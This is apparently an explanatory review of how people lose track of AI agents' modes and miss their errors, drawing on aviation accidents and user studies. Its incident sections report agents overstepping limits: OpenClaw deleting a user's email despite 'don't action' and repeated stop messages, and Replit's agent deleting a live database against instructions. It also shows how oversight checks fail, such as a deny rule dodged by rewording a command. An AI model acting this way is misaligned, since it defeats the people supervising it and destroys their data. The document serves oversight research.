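All of these conditions changed at once, so nobody can tell how many of the 46 points each one accounts for. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw the largest share of harmful requests but stopped fewer than Yan's participants did, probably because much of what made those requests harmful wasn't in the prompt.

When a GUI agent asks a traveler to approve a payment, the prompt is in plain language, as in Yan's study, but nearly every prompt is about something the traveler did ask for, as in Anthropic's. The traveler may also be busy with email when the prompt appears. None of these studies tested that combination. Hossain and colleagues call for experiments that vary how common harmful requests are. Researchers could show people the same plain-language prompts with 1 in 2, 1 in 20 or 1 in 200 of them harmful, and give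 half of the participants something else to do at the same time.

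## How do people lose track of what an automated system is doing?

People can lose track of an automated system when it is in a different mode from the one they have in mind. For example, a traveler who believes an agent will request confirmation before paying might answer email while waiting for the prompt. If the agent is set to pay without confirmation, no prompt appears, so reading prompts carefully doesn't help. Pilots have similar trouble with autopilot modes. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions that pilots ask when they describe such incidents, including "How did I get into this mode?" and "Why did it do this?"

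Such mode confusion can lead to a mode error, an action that suits the mode the person thinks the system is in but has a different effect in the actual mode. It can also lead to an automation surprise, in which the system does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. Operators often discover their confusion through such a surprise.

### One key, two meanings

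Someone who types a password with Caps Lock on makes a mode error. The psychologist Donald Norman wrote in the 1980s that designers can cause such errors by having people do something one way in one mode and another way in another. Early research on mode errors mostly concerned word processors and other simple devices, according to Sarter and Woods (1993) in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Those devices changed mode only when the user gave a command, and people tended to notice their mistakes quickly.

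Users can still make this simple kind of error with current agents. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab cycles through permission modes, including plan mode, in which Claude proposes changes without making them. But when Claude is waiting for an answer on its plan, Shift+Tab approves the plan, and Claude starts editing files. A user who dislikes the plan and presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode will therefore approve it by mistake. Anthropic tells users who want to leave plan mode at that point to press Escape first.

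### Automation that changes its own mode

An autopilot can change modes without the pilot commanding it at that moment, as when "altitude hold" takes over at 5,000 feet. The automation may also override the pilot's command to protect the aircraft. For example, if the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 commands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system switches to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe.

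Sarter and Woods argued that the older idea of mode error didn't cover systems that can change modes on their own. A word processor user makes a mode error by pressing something, but a pilot can also make one by failing to notice a mode change that requires them to step in. Pilots therefore need what they call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. This takes more effort as the number of options grows. The system Sarter and Woods studied offered at least five ways to change altitude, its status had to be pieced together from several displays, and either pilot could change the settings.

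The crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990 shows how an ordinary input can change the mode as a side effect. The pilot selected a lower altitude during the approach. This usually only gives the autopilot a new target, but during an approach it also activates a mode called "open descent" if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target, as this one was. The engines went to idle, and the automation held the selected speed by descending steeply. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realize how close the aircraft was to the earlier target, and so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover the aircraft with its engines at idle.

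According to Woods and Sarter, such surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also found that crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the displays. By then, there may be little time left to recover. Similarly, a traveler who discovers the agent's mode from a credit card charge may have little time left to correct the mistake.

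### Twenty pilots and an aborted takeoff

Sarter and Woods tested how well airline pilots understood their automation. Twenty pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with modern computerized cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on the type. An instructor acted as copilot and air traffic controller. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots what they expected the automation to do.

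Just before takeoff, researchers asked each of 20 pilots how to abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the thrust levers toward takeoff power. If the pilot pulls them back without switching it off, it can push them forward again while the pilot is trying to stop. Sixteen pilots described pulling back the thrust levers, reversing thrust and braking, but left out the autothrottle. Three of them realized their omission when the researchers asked about the autothrottle. The other four pilots gave the right procedure at once, though one of them thought it was just the standard routine and didn't know what it was for.

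Most also couldn't predict what the mode display would show. During the takeoff roll, it first shows "N1", meaning the autothrottle is setting takeoff power, then "THR HOLD", meaning the pilot can now move the levers by hand.

| Question | Pilots who answered correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How do you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 |
| Which two autothrottle modes will the display show during takeoff? | 5 |
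| At what altitude does the go-around mode become available? | 5 |
| What are the three ways to leave the approach mode? | 3 |
| How does the system hold its speed in one common type of descent? | 9 |

The same pilots had little difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They had learned to make the system work in normal flight, which seldom exposed the gaps in their knowledge. One of them said afterward that they had been unaware of such a gap.

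Experience helped with some errors. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would fly the aircraft to it, and were surprised when nothing happened. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each. But experience made no major difference to how pilots performed on most of the other tasks, including the aborted takeoff. Pilots rarely abort a takeoff at 40 knots, so they may learn nothing about it in a thousand hours of flying.

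The researchers also made the glideslope signal, which guides an aircraft down to the runway, fail during the final approach. The indicator and some guidance bars disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing something from a screen is a poor way to signal a failure. A GUI agent uses the same kind of signal when the only sign that its mode has changed is that a prompt no longer appears.

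The study is evidence that trained, experienced people can use automation daily and still have a wrong idea of what it will do in an unusual situation. It is weaker evidence of how often pilots make such errors in flight, because the researchers built the scenario around problems they already knew about from surveys and from watching training. The pilots also described the aborted takeoff instead of performing it, and two said they would keep a hand on the throttles "just in case", which would have worked.

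### Three accidents

On January 20, 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, was approaching Strasbourg at night. Its pilots used the same knob and display window to set either the angle of the flight path or the vertical speed, depending on the mode. The crew probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at approach speed means losing about 800 feet a minute. In vertical speed mode, the digits "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended about four times as fast as intended and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

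French investigators could not prove that this happened, though it remains the usual explanation. Sarter and Woods describe the same display problem in a modern cockpit. A pilot would say "two thousand five hundred feet" for a vertical speed target and "two-point-five degrees" for a flight path angle target. These are easy to tell apart in speech but look almost the same in the display window. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed in four digits.

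The crew of Asiana Flight 214 wrongly believed that the automation was maintaining the airspeed they wanted. On July 6, 2013, their Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco, and the pilot selected a mode for changing altitude quickly. The crew had set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft started to climb toward that altitude. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "HOLD", a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and doesn't control speed.

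Nobody in the Asiana cockpit recognized that the autothrottle would no longer move the thrust levers. The speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137. The crew tried to climb away too late, and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. US investigators found that the pilot had misunderstood how the autothrottle worked. He had assumed that it was still active. Most of the pilots in the earlier simulator study had made the reverse mistake, assuming that the levers would stay where they put them even though the autothrottle was still active.

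A ship's officer can have hours to notice a mode change and still miss it. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours.

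The receiver did signal the change, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on showed "DR" and "SOL" on a display about three inches high. It could also set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. It marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The watch officers all knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, but testified that they hadn't seen them while on duty.

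The ship drifted off course by an average of about half a mile an hour. Some of the officers' checks could not reveal this because they used the same faulty position. The captain looked at the hourly positions on the chart and at a map on the radar screen, and both showed the ship on its track. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes, couldn't identify it by eye because of the glare, and reported that the ship had passed the buoy. The next officer told the captain that he had seen the second buoy, although he hadn't; he had checked the GPS, which showed the ship on course. Lookouts told that officer about red lights to port, and later about blue and white water ahead, but he took no action.

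The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 10:25 p.m. on June 10, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. A second navigation system, Loran-C, was working and showed the true position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles a few hours later. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also blamed the design of the bridge system and the company's training.

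### Three ways to be wrong about a mode

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, trace mode problems to three sources. A person may misidentify the current mode, not understand how the system behaves in it, or be unable to predict what the next mode change will do. The Air Inter crew probably misidentified the mode. The Asiana pilot didn't understand what the autothrottle did in "HOLD". The Bangalore pilot didn't predict that selecting a lower altitude would change the mode. The three sources overlap, since someone who fails to predict a mode change will then be wrong about the current mode.

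They define a mode as a system's "manner of behavior". A complex system has several parts, each with its own modes, so its full state is a list with one entry per part:

s = (m₁, m₂, …, mₙ).

For a browser agent, m₁ might be the supervision mode, m₂ whether the user has given the current site a standing permission, and m₃ whether the agent or the user is operating the browser. A label such as "Manual" shows only m₁. With three supervision modes and ten sites that the user has either approved permanently or not, there are 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible states, before counting who is in control. Of the ten site permissions, only the current site's matters at any moment, but the user may have set it months ago.

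### Mistaking the current mode

A standing permission can make a cautious mode behave like a permissive one. Suppose the traveler chose "Allow all for this website" on the airline's site in the spring, while checking a seat map with Claude in Chrome. In the fall, the traveler selects "Manual" for the rebooking and expects Claude to ask before each step. Because the earlier permission still applies, Claude can add a second bag without asking. The "Manual" label is accurate, but the traveler is mistaken about which mode applies on this site. ChatGPT's "Always allow" setting for websites could mislead people in the same way, though ChatGPT should still ask about payments.

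An update can also change the mode. Since version 2.1.283, Auto has been Claude Code's default mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. The first time this default applies in a terminal, Claude Code shows a notice at the top of the session. After that, the status bar shows the active mode, as the flight mode annunciator does in a cockpit. A user who misses the notice may think Claude isn't prompting because it is doing nothing worth asking about.

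Users can also mistake Manual for Auto. If a project's own settings file makes Auto the default, Claude Code ignores that setting and can start in Manual without an error message. This mistake is only annoying, because unexpected prompts reveal it at once. Mistaking Auto for Manual is dangerous, and there are no such prompts to reveal it.

### Not knowing what the mode does

Users can read a mode's label correctly and still misunderstand what the mode does. For example, Claude Code's status bar labels one mode "accept edits on". As the name suggests, Claude can then edit files in the working folder without asking, but it can also move and delete files there without asking, by running common shell commands. Someone who chose this mode because edits are easy to undo might not have agreed to deletions.

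Plan mode can work differently in two sessions that show the same label. Normally, Claude can't edit the user's files until the user approves the plan. But if the user started a terminal session with the option to bypass permissions available, plan mode doesn't block edits. The Asiana pilot had a similar problem, because an earlier choice had left a familiar system without a protection he expected.

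These examples come from a coding agent, whose maker documents its modes in unusual detail. Users can misunderstand GUI agents in similar ways. A traveler may think "ask first" covers every risk, but approving each new app doesn't mean approving each action the agent takes inside it. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see. A user can watch the mouse pointer move across the airline's page but can't tell from it whether the next click will trigger an approval prompt.

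### Not predicting the next change

Claude Code switches from Auto to asking the user after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. When the user approves the action in the next prompt, Auto resumes. The approval therefore both allows the action and turns Auto back on, much as the altitude selection at Bangalore had two effects. A user who has just seen a prompt might reasonably expect another before the next risky action, and may look away just as the reviewer takes over again.

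Some prompts for shell commands also let users approve the command and change the mode for the rest of the session with a single answer, "Yes, and switch to auto mode". The wording is clear, but people who approve from habit may not read it.

Switching to a mode that sounds more careful can remove a check. In Auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as one covering all Python programs, so the reviewer checks those programs before they run. It restores the rules when the user leaves Auto. If a user with such a rule switches to Manual to watch Claude more closely, Python programs can then run without either the reviewer or the user checking them. This could affect many Claude Code users, since many have allowed whole programming languages.

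| What the user does in Claude Code | What the user probably expects | What also happens |
|---|---|---|
| Presses Shift+Tab when a plan is awaiting approval | To leave plan mode | Claude Code approves the plan |
| Approves an action after repeated blocks | One action goes ahead | Auto mode resumes |
| Switches from Auto to Manual | More questions | Broad allow rules apply again |

None of this shows that users are confused. Each behavior has a sensible purpose, and a user who has read the documentation can predict it. But most pilots in the simulator study couldn't predict their system's mode changes even after formal training on it, and few people who use an agent have had formal training.

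### After the user takes over

When a person takes over a task from an agent and later hands it back, each has to find out what the other has done. The agent's makers can help by choosing when it hands over control, but *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of GUI agents and manipulative web pages, notes that current agents hand over in only a few situations. When a request is ambiguous, they often go ahead on default assumptions.

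Nobody appears to have published a study of what happens after a user takes over from a GUI agent, so cockpit research is the only guide. The trainees who entered a target but forgot to activate a mode thought they had given the automation an instruction, while it was still waiting for one. A traveler who takes over the browser to type a password could make the same mistake and come back an hour later to find the agent waiting for a message to continue. The opposite mistake, believing that the agent is waiting when it has resumed, could cost the traveler money.

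A takeover can also be partial. The Asiana pilot took the controls from the autopilot and assumed that the autothrottle would control the speed. Some agents work through several channels at once, such as a browser and a direct link to an email account. A user who takes control of the browser may wrongly assume that the agent has stopped working in the email account too. The agent can also miss what the user has done. If the traveler changes the 9:40 flight to an 11:15 by hand, the agent's record of the task may still list the 9:40, and the agent will detect the change only if a later screenshot shows the departure time.

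### "Confirm before acting"

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described how an agent had started deleting her email. Willison quotes her account and describes her screenshots. The agent was OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers, and Yue was using it on a Mac mini. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it, "don't action until I tell you to."

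When the agent began to delete messages in bulk, Yue wrote to it from her phone. She asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and had told it to stop three times by 6:03, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini to stop it. In a message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she said she could do so only by ending all of its processes. It isn't clear how much she lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, but a command in the screenshot was meant for messages from before February 15 that weren't on a list to keep.

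Yue explained that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a long conversation so that the model can keep working. She believed the instruction to wait was lost during compaction, but she posted no technical analysis. The agent later wrote "I violated it", but only after she had told it what had happened, so its reply is poor evidence of the cause.

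Yue expected the agent to ask first, and for weeks it did. But OpenClaw asked only as long as the model read and followed a sentence in its conversation history; no mode required it to ask. When the sentence disappeared, nothing else prevented the agent from acting without asking. Her account mentions no sign of the change, so she was much like the officers on the *Royal Majesty*, who kept trusting a position after the receiver had lost its satellites. Her attempts to stop the agent were also only messages. Ending its processes worked because that didn't depend on the model following instructions.

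The problem couldn't have appeared in the test inbox, which was too small to trigger compaction. Weeks of good results there showed only how the agent handled short conversations, just as routine flights show a pilot only how the automation handles routine conditions. Yue called the error a "rookie mistake", but an expert in AI safety made it, which suggests that it is hard to foresee.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of proposed and commercial agents, separates limits that depend on the agent's best efforts, limits that another AI model checks, and limits that ordinary software enforces. It found that the five commercial agents it examined put little emphasis on the last kind. Claude Code offers all three:

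| How the user sets the limit | What applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't delete anything" | The agent | The agent disregards it, or compaction removes it |
| The same instruction, in Auto mode | The automated reviewer as well | The reviewer misjudges an action, or compaction removes the instruction |
| A "deny" rule in the settings | Ordinary software | The agent writes the command in a form that the rule doesn't match |

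The reviewer is a second model that rereads the conversation at each check, so it can't enforce an instruction that compaction has removed. This gives the two models a shared point of failure, like the GPS that both the chart and the radar map relied on aboard the *Royal Majesty*. Anthropic warns about compaction and recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

OpenClaw ran typed commands instead of working through the screen, but the distinction applies just as well to GUI agents, whose users set most limits in a sentence. "Same fare class, one checked bag" and "ask me before you pay" are both instructions in a conversation. The traveler can safely forget the second one if the agent's software also halts every payment, but otherwise that instruction is the only safeguard. In July 2025, the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a live database even though a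 company founder who was using it had repeatedly told it to make no changes.

### How much evidence there is from agent users

There is almost no direct evidence of mode confusion among people who use agents. No published study seems to have measured how often users of GUI or coding agents are wrong about which mode their agent is in. The reasons to expect mode confusion come from cockpit research, a few incidents, and agents' product documentation, which describes the same features that confuse pilots.

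*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of incidents, but it can't settle how people lose track of what an agent is doing. It classifies 695 reported failures, including many with chatbots and voice assistants. In 38, users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do, and in 81 they couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. In another, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an early GUI agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

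The egg purchase was clearly an automation surprise. Whether it was also mode confusion depends on what the journalist believed about Operator's settings, and incident reports seldom include that. Wang and colleagues note that these reports rarely record details such as approval requirements consistently. Their 12 categories don't include mode confusion, and their counts reflect which failures people publicized.

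In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, 16 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask first" for all four categories of action, but 5 of the assistant's 18 actions fell outside those categories and ran without a prompt. Yan didn't test whether people had expected this. Participants rated how well they understood the assistant and how predictable it was, and the rule writers' ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who approved every action. But these ratings can't rule out confusion, since Sarter and Woods found that pilots tended to overestimate how well they understood their automation.

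Their method would be easy to adapt to GUI agents. Researchers could pause a session at several points, for example just after an automatic fallback or a takeover, and ask the user whether the agent will stop and ask before it sends the next message or makes the next payment. They could then let the agent continue and count how often the user was wrong. The most important errors would be those where the user expected the agent to ask and it didn't.

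## Do people catch an agent's mistakes by watching it or reviewing its work?

If an agent makes a mistake without stopping to ask, its user can still catch the mistake while the agent works or after it has finished. The traveler could see the second checked bag appear in the booking form, or find it later in the summary.

People can miss an agent's mistake because they aren't looking, as when a traveler reads email while the agent fills in the form. They may also look and judge the action reasonable, as when a traveler sees "2 bags" and assumes that the new fare includes two. A more noticeable signal could help the first traveler, but the second has already seen the signal and needs to know the baggage cost or the original request.

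### Where pilots look

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of what airline pilots look at while the automation flies the plane. Ten captains and ten first officers, all experienced on the Boeing 747-400, each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A researcher acted as the other pilot, and the flight included several events to test the pilots' monitoring. The team tracked the pilots' eye movements and afterwards tested how well they understood the automation.

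The pilots, who were experienced, looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the display of automation modes. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected was engaged, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the mode display but didn't work out what the mode meant for the aircraft. The researchers partly blamed gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the modes, which looking more often would not fix.

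Eye tracking is better at detecting when people fail to look at information than when they look at it but fail to understand it. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns that a pilot can look at an indication without understanding it, and can also be aware of information without looking directly at it.

A pilot's mind can also wander while their eyes are on the instruments. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, who asked 18 pilots in a 747-400 simulator what they were thinking about as they flew. With more automation, the pilots thought more about planning ahead. But they also thought more about unrelated things when the flight was going well, which is when a supervisor has to notice the first sign of trouble.

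### Out of the loop and out of practice

People who watch a system do a task tend to understand the situation less well than people who do the task themselves. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a simulated driving task in which an expert system gave people different amounts of help choosing routes, from none to making the decision for them.

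When the expert system failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to make decisions by hand. They had taken in the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from working on a problem to passively receiving an answer. If they are right, a traveler could watch every page of a booking and still not know why the agent had rejected the earlier flight.

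A supervisor can lose track of a task within minutes but loses the skill to do it much more slowly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, described this loss of skill in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when something unusual happens. Unusual situations demand more skill than routine ones, but the operator now gets less practice.

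Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarize it as "Oversight degrades the overseer". This loss of skill probably matters less for booking a flight, which most people can still do by hand after a year without practice, than for programming or accounting.

Bainbridge also argued that checking a computer's decisions is hard even for a skilled operator. Designers often install a computer because it can decide faster than a person or take more into account. The operator then can't check each decision by working it out again, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Studies have found that people who review agents' work often judge it by whether it seems acceptable, too.

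### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

"Dark patterns" are page designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that allows data sharing. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people used eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They weren't told the study was about manipulation.

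Participants watched a recording of Operator, which made the supervision less realistic. They could pause it, let it continue to signal approval, or skip ahead to signal disagreement. The researchers report that people were less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their table shows that supervisors did better than people working alone in only ten tasks, equally well in four and worse in two.

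Much of that benefit may also have come from Operator rather than from its supervisors. In an earlier phase with no supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behavior, those five tasks are the best test of what the supervisors added:

| Trick | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
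|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, people avoided these five tricks 33 percent of the time when working alone and 54 percent when supervising the agent. Each group had only 10 to 12 people per task, so the drop for registration represents about one person. The overall improvement is more convincing, but it doesn't show that continuous watching works. Participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked about it, and otherwise tended to accept its actions unless something looked unexpected.

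They also avoided some tricks without recognizing them. Many stopped the task when Operator did something they didn't expect, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a sensible precaution, but stopping had no downside for them because they had no real purchase to complete, whereas a traveler who stops an agent still has to book a flight.

People also looked at less when they were supervising. Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. Some of this small difference could be because Operator avoided tricks that a person would have run into. But several participants said they looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Researchers call this attentional tunneling.

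The display made supervision harder. It showed Operator's written account of its work beside its actions on the page, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. A person working out whether the agent picked the cheapest product has less attention left for the ticked box below it.

### Changing the plan or stopping the action

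*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising a GUI agent. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person was involved. The study had 48 participants and used live websites.

The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people faced a problematic action than on whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions during the run didn't improve as much.

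A plan can therefore help even if it doesn't make anyone a better supervisor. If q is the share of tasks in which the agent does something problematic, and s is the share of those actions that the user stops, the share of tasks in which one gets through is

q(1 − s).

Suppose the agent attempts a problematic action in 20 percent of tasks (q) and users stop half of those actions (s). Then 10 percent of tasks go wrong. If agreeing on a plan first cuts q to 10 percent, only 5 percent go wrong, even though users still stop just half. To get the same result by watching alone, users would have to stop three-quarters of the problematic actions.

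Being able to stop the agent wasn't enough. Participants' comments suggest that whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could tell, while the agent was running, that a risky moment needed their judgment. Participants didn't rate any one strategy best on every measure.

### Small errors in a long record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies that looked more closely at how people find an agent's errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a browser and shows its plan, a written log of its actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

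In the first study, people supervised three agent tasks at once: ordering a pizza online, collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and working out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ended in technical failures or ran out of time, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

The aquarium errors were easy to overlook. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this: one had been prompted about it by the software, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

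Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, which is how current products are meant to work. But they found the log long and repetitive when they returned. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the log only if the answer seemed wrong. An estimated ticket price looks like a real one, so it gives them no reason to check.

### "The process looked reasonable"

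For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of a finished task and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second used citations to link each statement to a screenshot. The third, a "specification", listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

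| Summary | Wrong answers that people identified | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 9 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. People's explanations for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often wrote that the agent's process had been logical, or close to what they would have done themselves. But people can approve of a sensible series of steps without noticing that the agent misread a price or compared options for the wrong day.

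The third study compared a new interface with a copy of the existing one. The new interface listed requirements and assumptions, marked whether each requirement had been met, and linked every item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged two correct and two incorrect answers with each interface.

Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73 percent) with the old interface and 37 of 48 (77 percent) with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting two more right answers.

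People found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few participants this too could be chance. More worryingly, when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

The green check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the list by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the list showed a check mark. Such a summary can help people navigate the agent's work, but it isn't independent evidence that the work is correct.

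### Checks that couldn't find the error

Programmers reviewing an agent's code also approved work that looked right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python a coding agent and six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it was wrong and failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it was wrong but passed the tests, which the researchers call a silent defect.

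Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own inputs, edit it or question the agent. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but a silent defect made it ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In all but six of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests. The 43 defects that remained show where the checking went wrong:

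| What the participant did | Defects that remained |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

So only a small share of the failures happened because people didn't check at all. In the largest group, people checked, but in ways that would probably have given the same result with or without the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. A traveler does something similar by opening the booking summary, seeing "Thursday" and closing it without reading the line about bags.

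Participants were usually confident even when they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect.

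More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, as Bainbridge's argument requires. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of using AI agents did no better than the rest. These results suggest that a programmer whose skills fade would become a worse reviewer, but they don't show that using agents erodes skill. In an earlier set of interviews, one person said their coding was "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

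### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

In interviews before the experiment, people said that an obvious mistake could make them start paying attention. The experiment gave this some support. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came between the failure and the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the extra care fades quickly. The second figure comes from just six people, and the silent defects varied greatly in difficulty, with one fixed 75 percent of the time and another 8 percent. The gap remained after adjusting for difficulty.

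But fading attention can't fully explain the result. Participants fixed about 40 percent of silent defects when the visible failure came later in the same set of tasks. If a failure made people more careful only for a while, their success rate should have fallen back to about 40 percent, not to 9. Either one correct task made people less careful than they were at the start, or the 9 percent is partly due to chance in a very small group.

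Participants also fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, going from 10 of 36 in the first half of the study to 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both halves but recognized the defect more often in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. People who use agents at home rarely get a list of the errors they missed.

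### Trusting the plan

The strategies that professional developers describe could allow the same mistakes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most of the developers used coding agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

These developers rarely watched an agent work. They usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. Watching also had limited value because correcting an agent partway through often failed. One developer said they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

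Participants put more effort into the plan, and many then treated it as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One, who reported looking at the plan and the result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading, but an agent can carry out every step of its plan and still add a bag the plan never mentioned. Taking part in the planning doesn't reliably solve this. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that it did not lead users to trust an agent appropriately.

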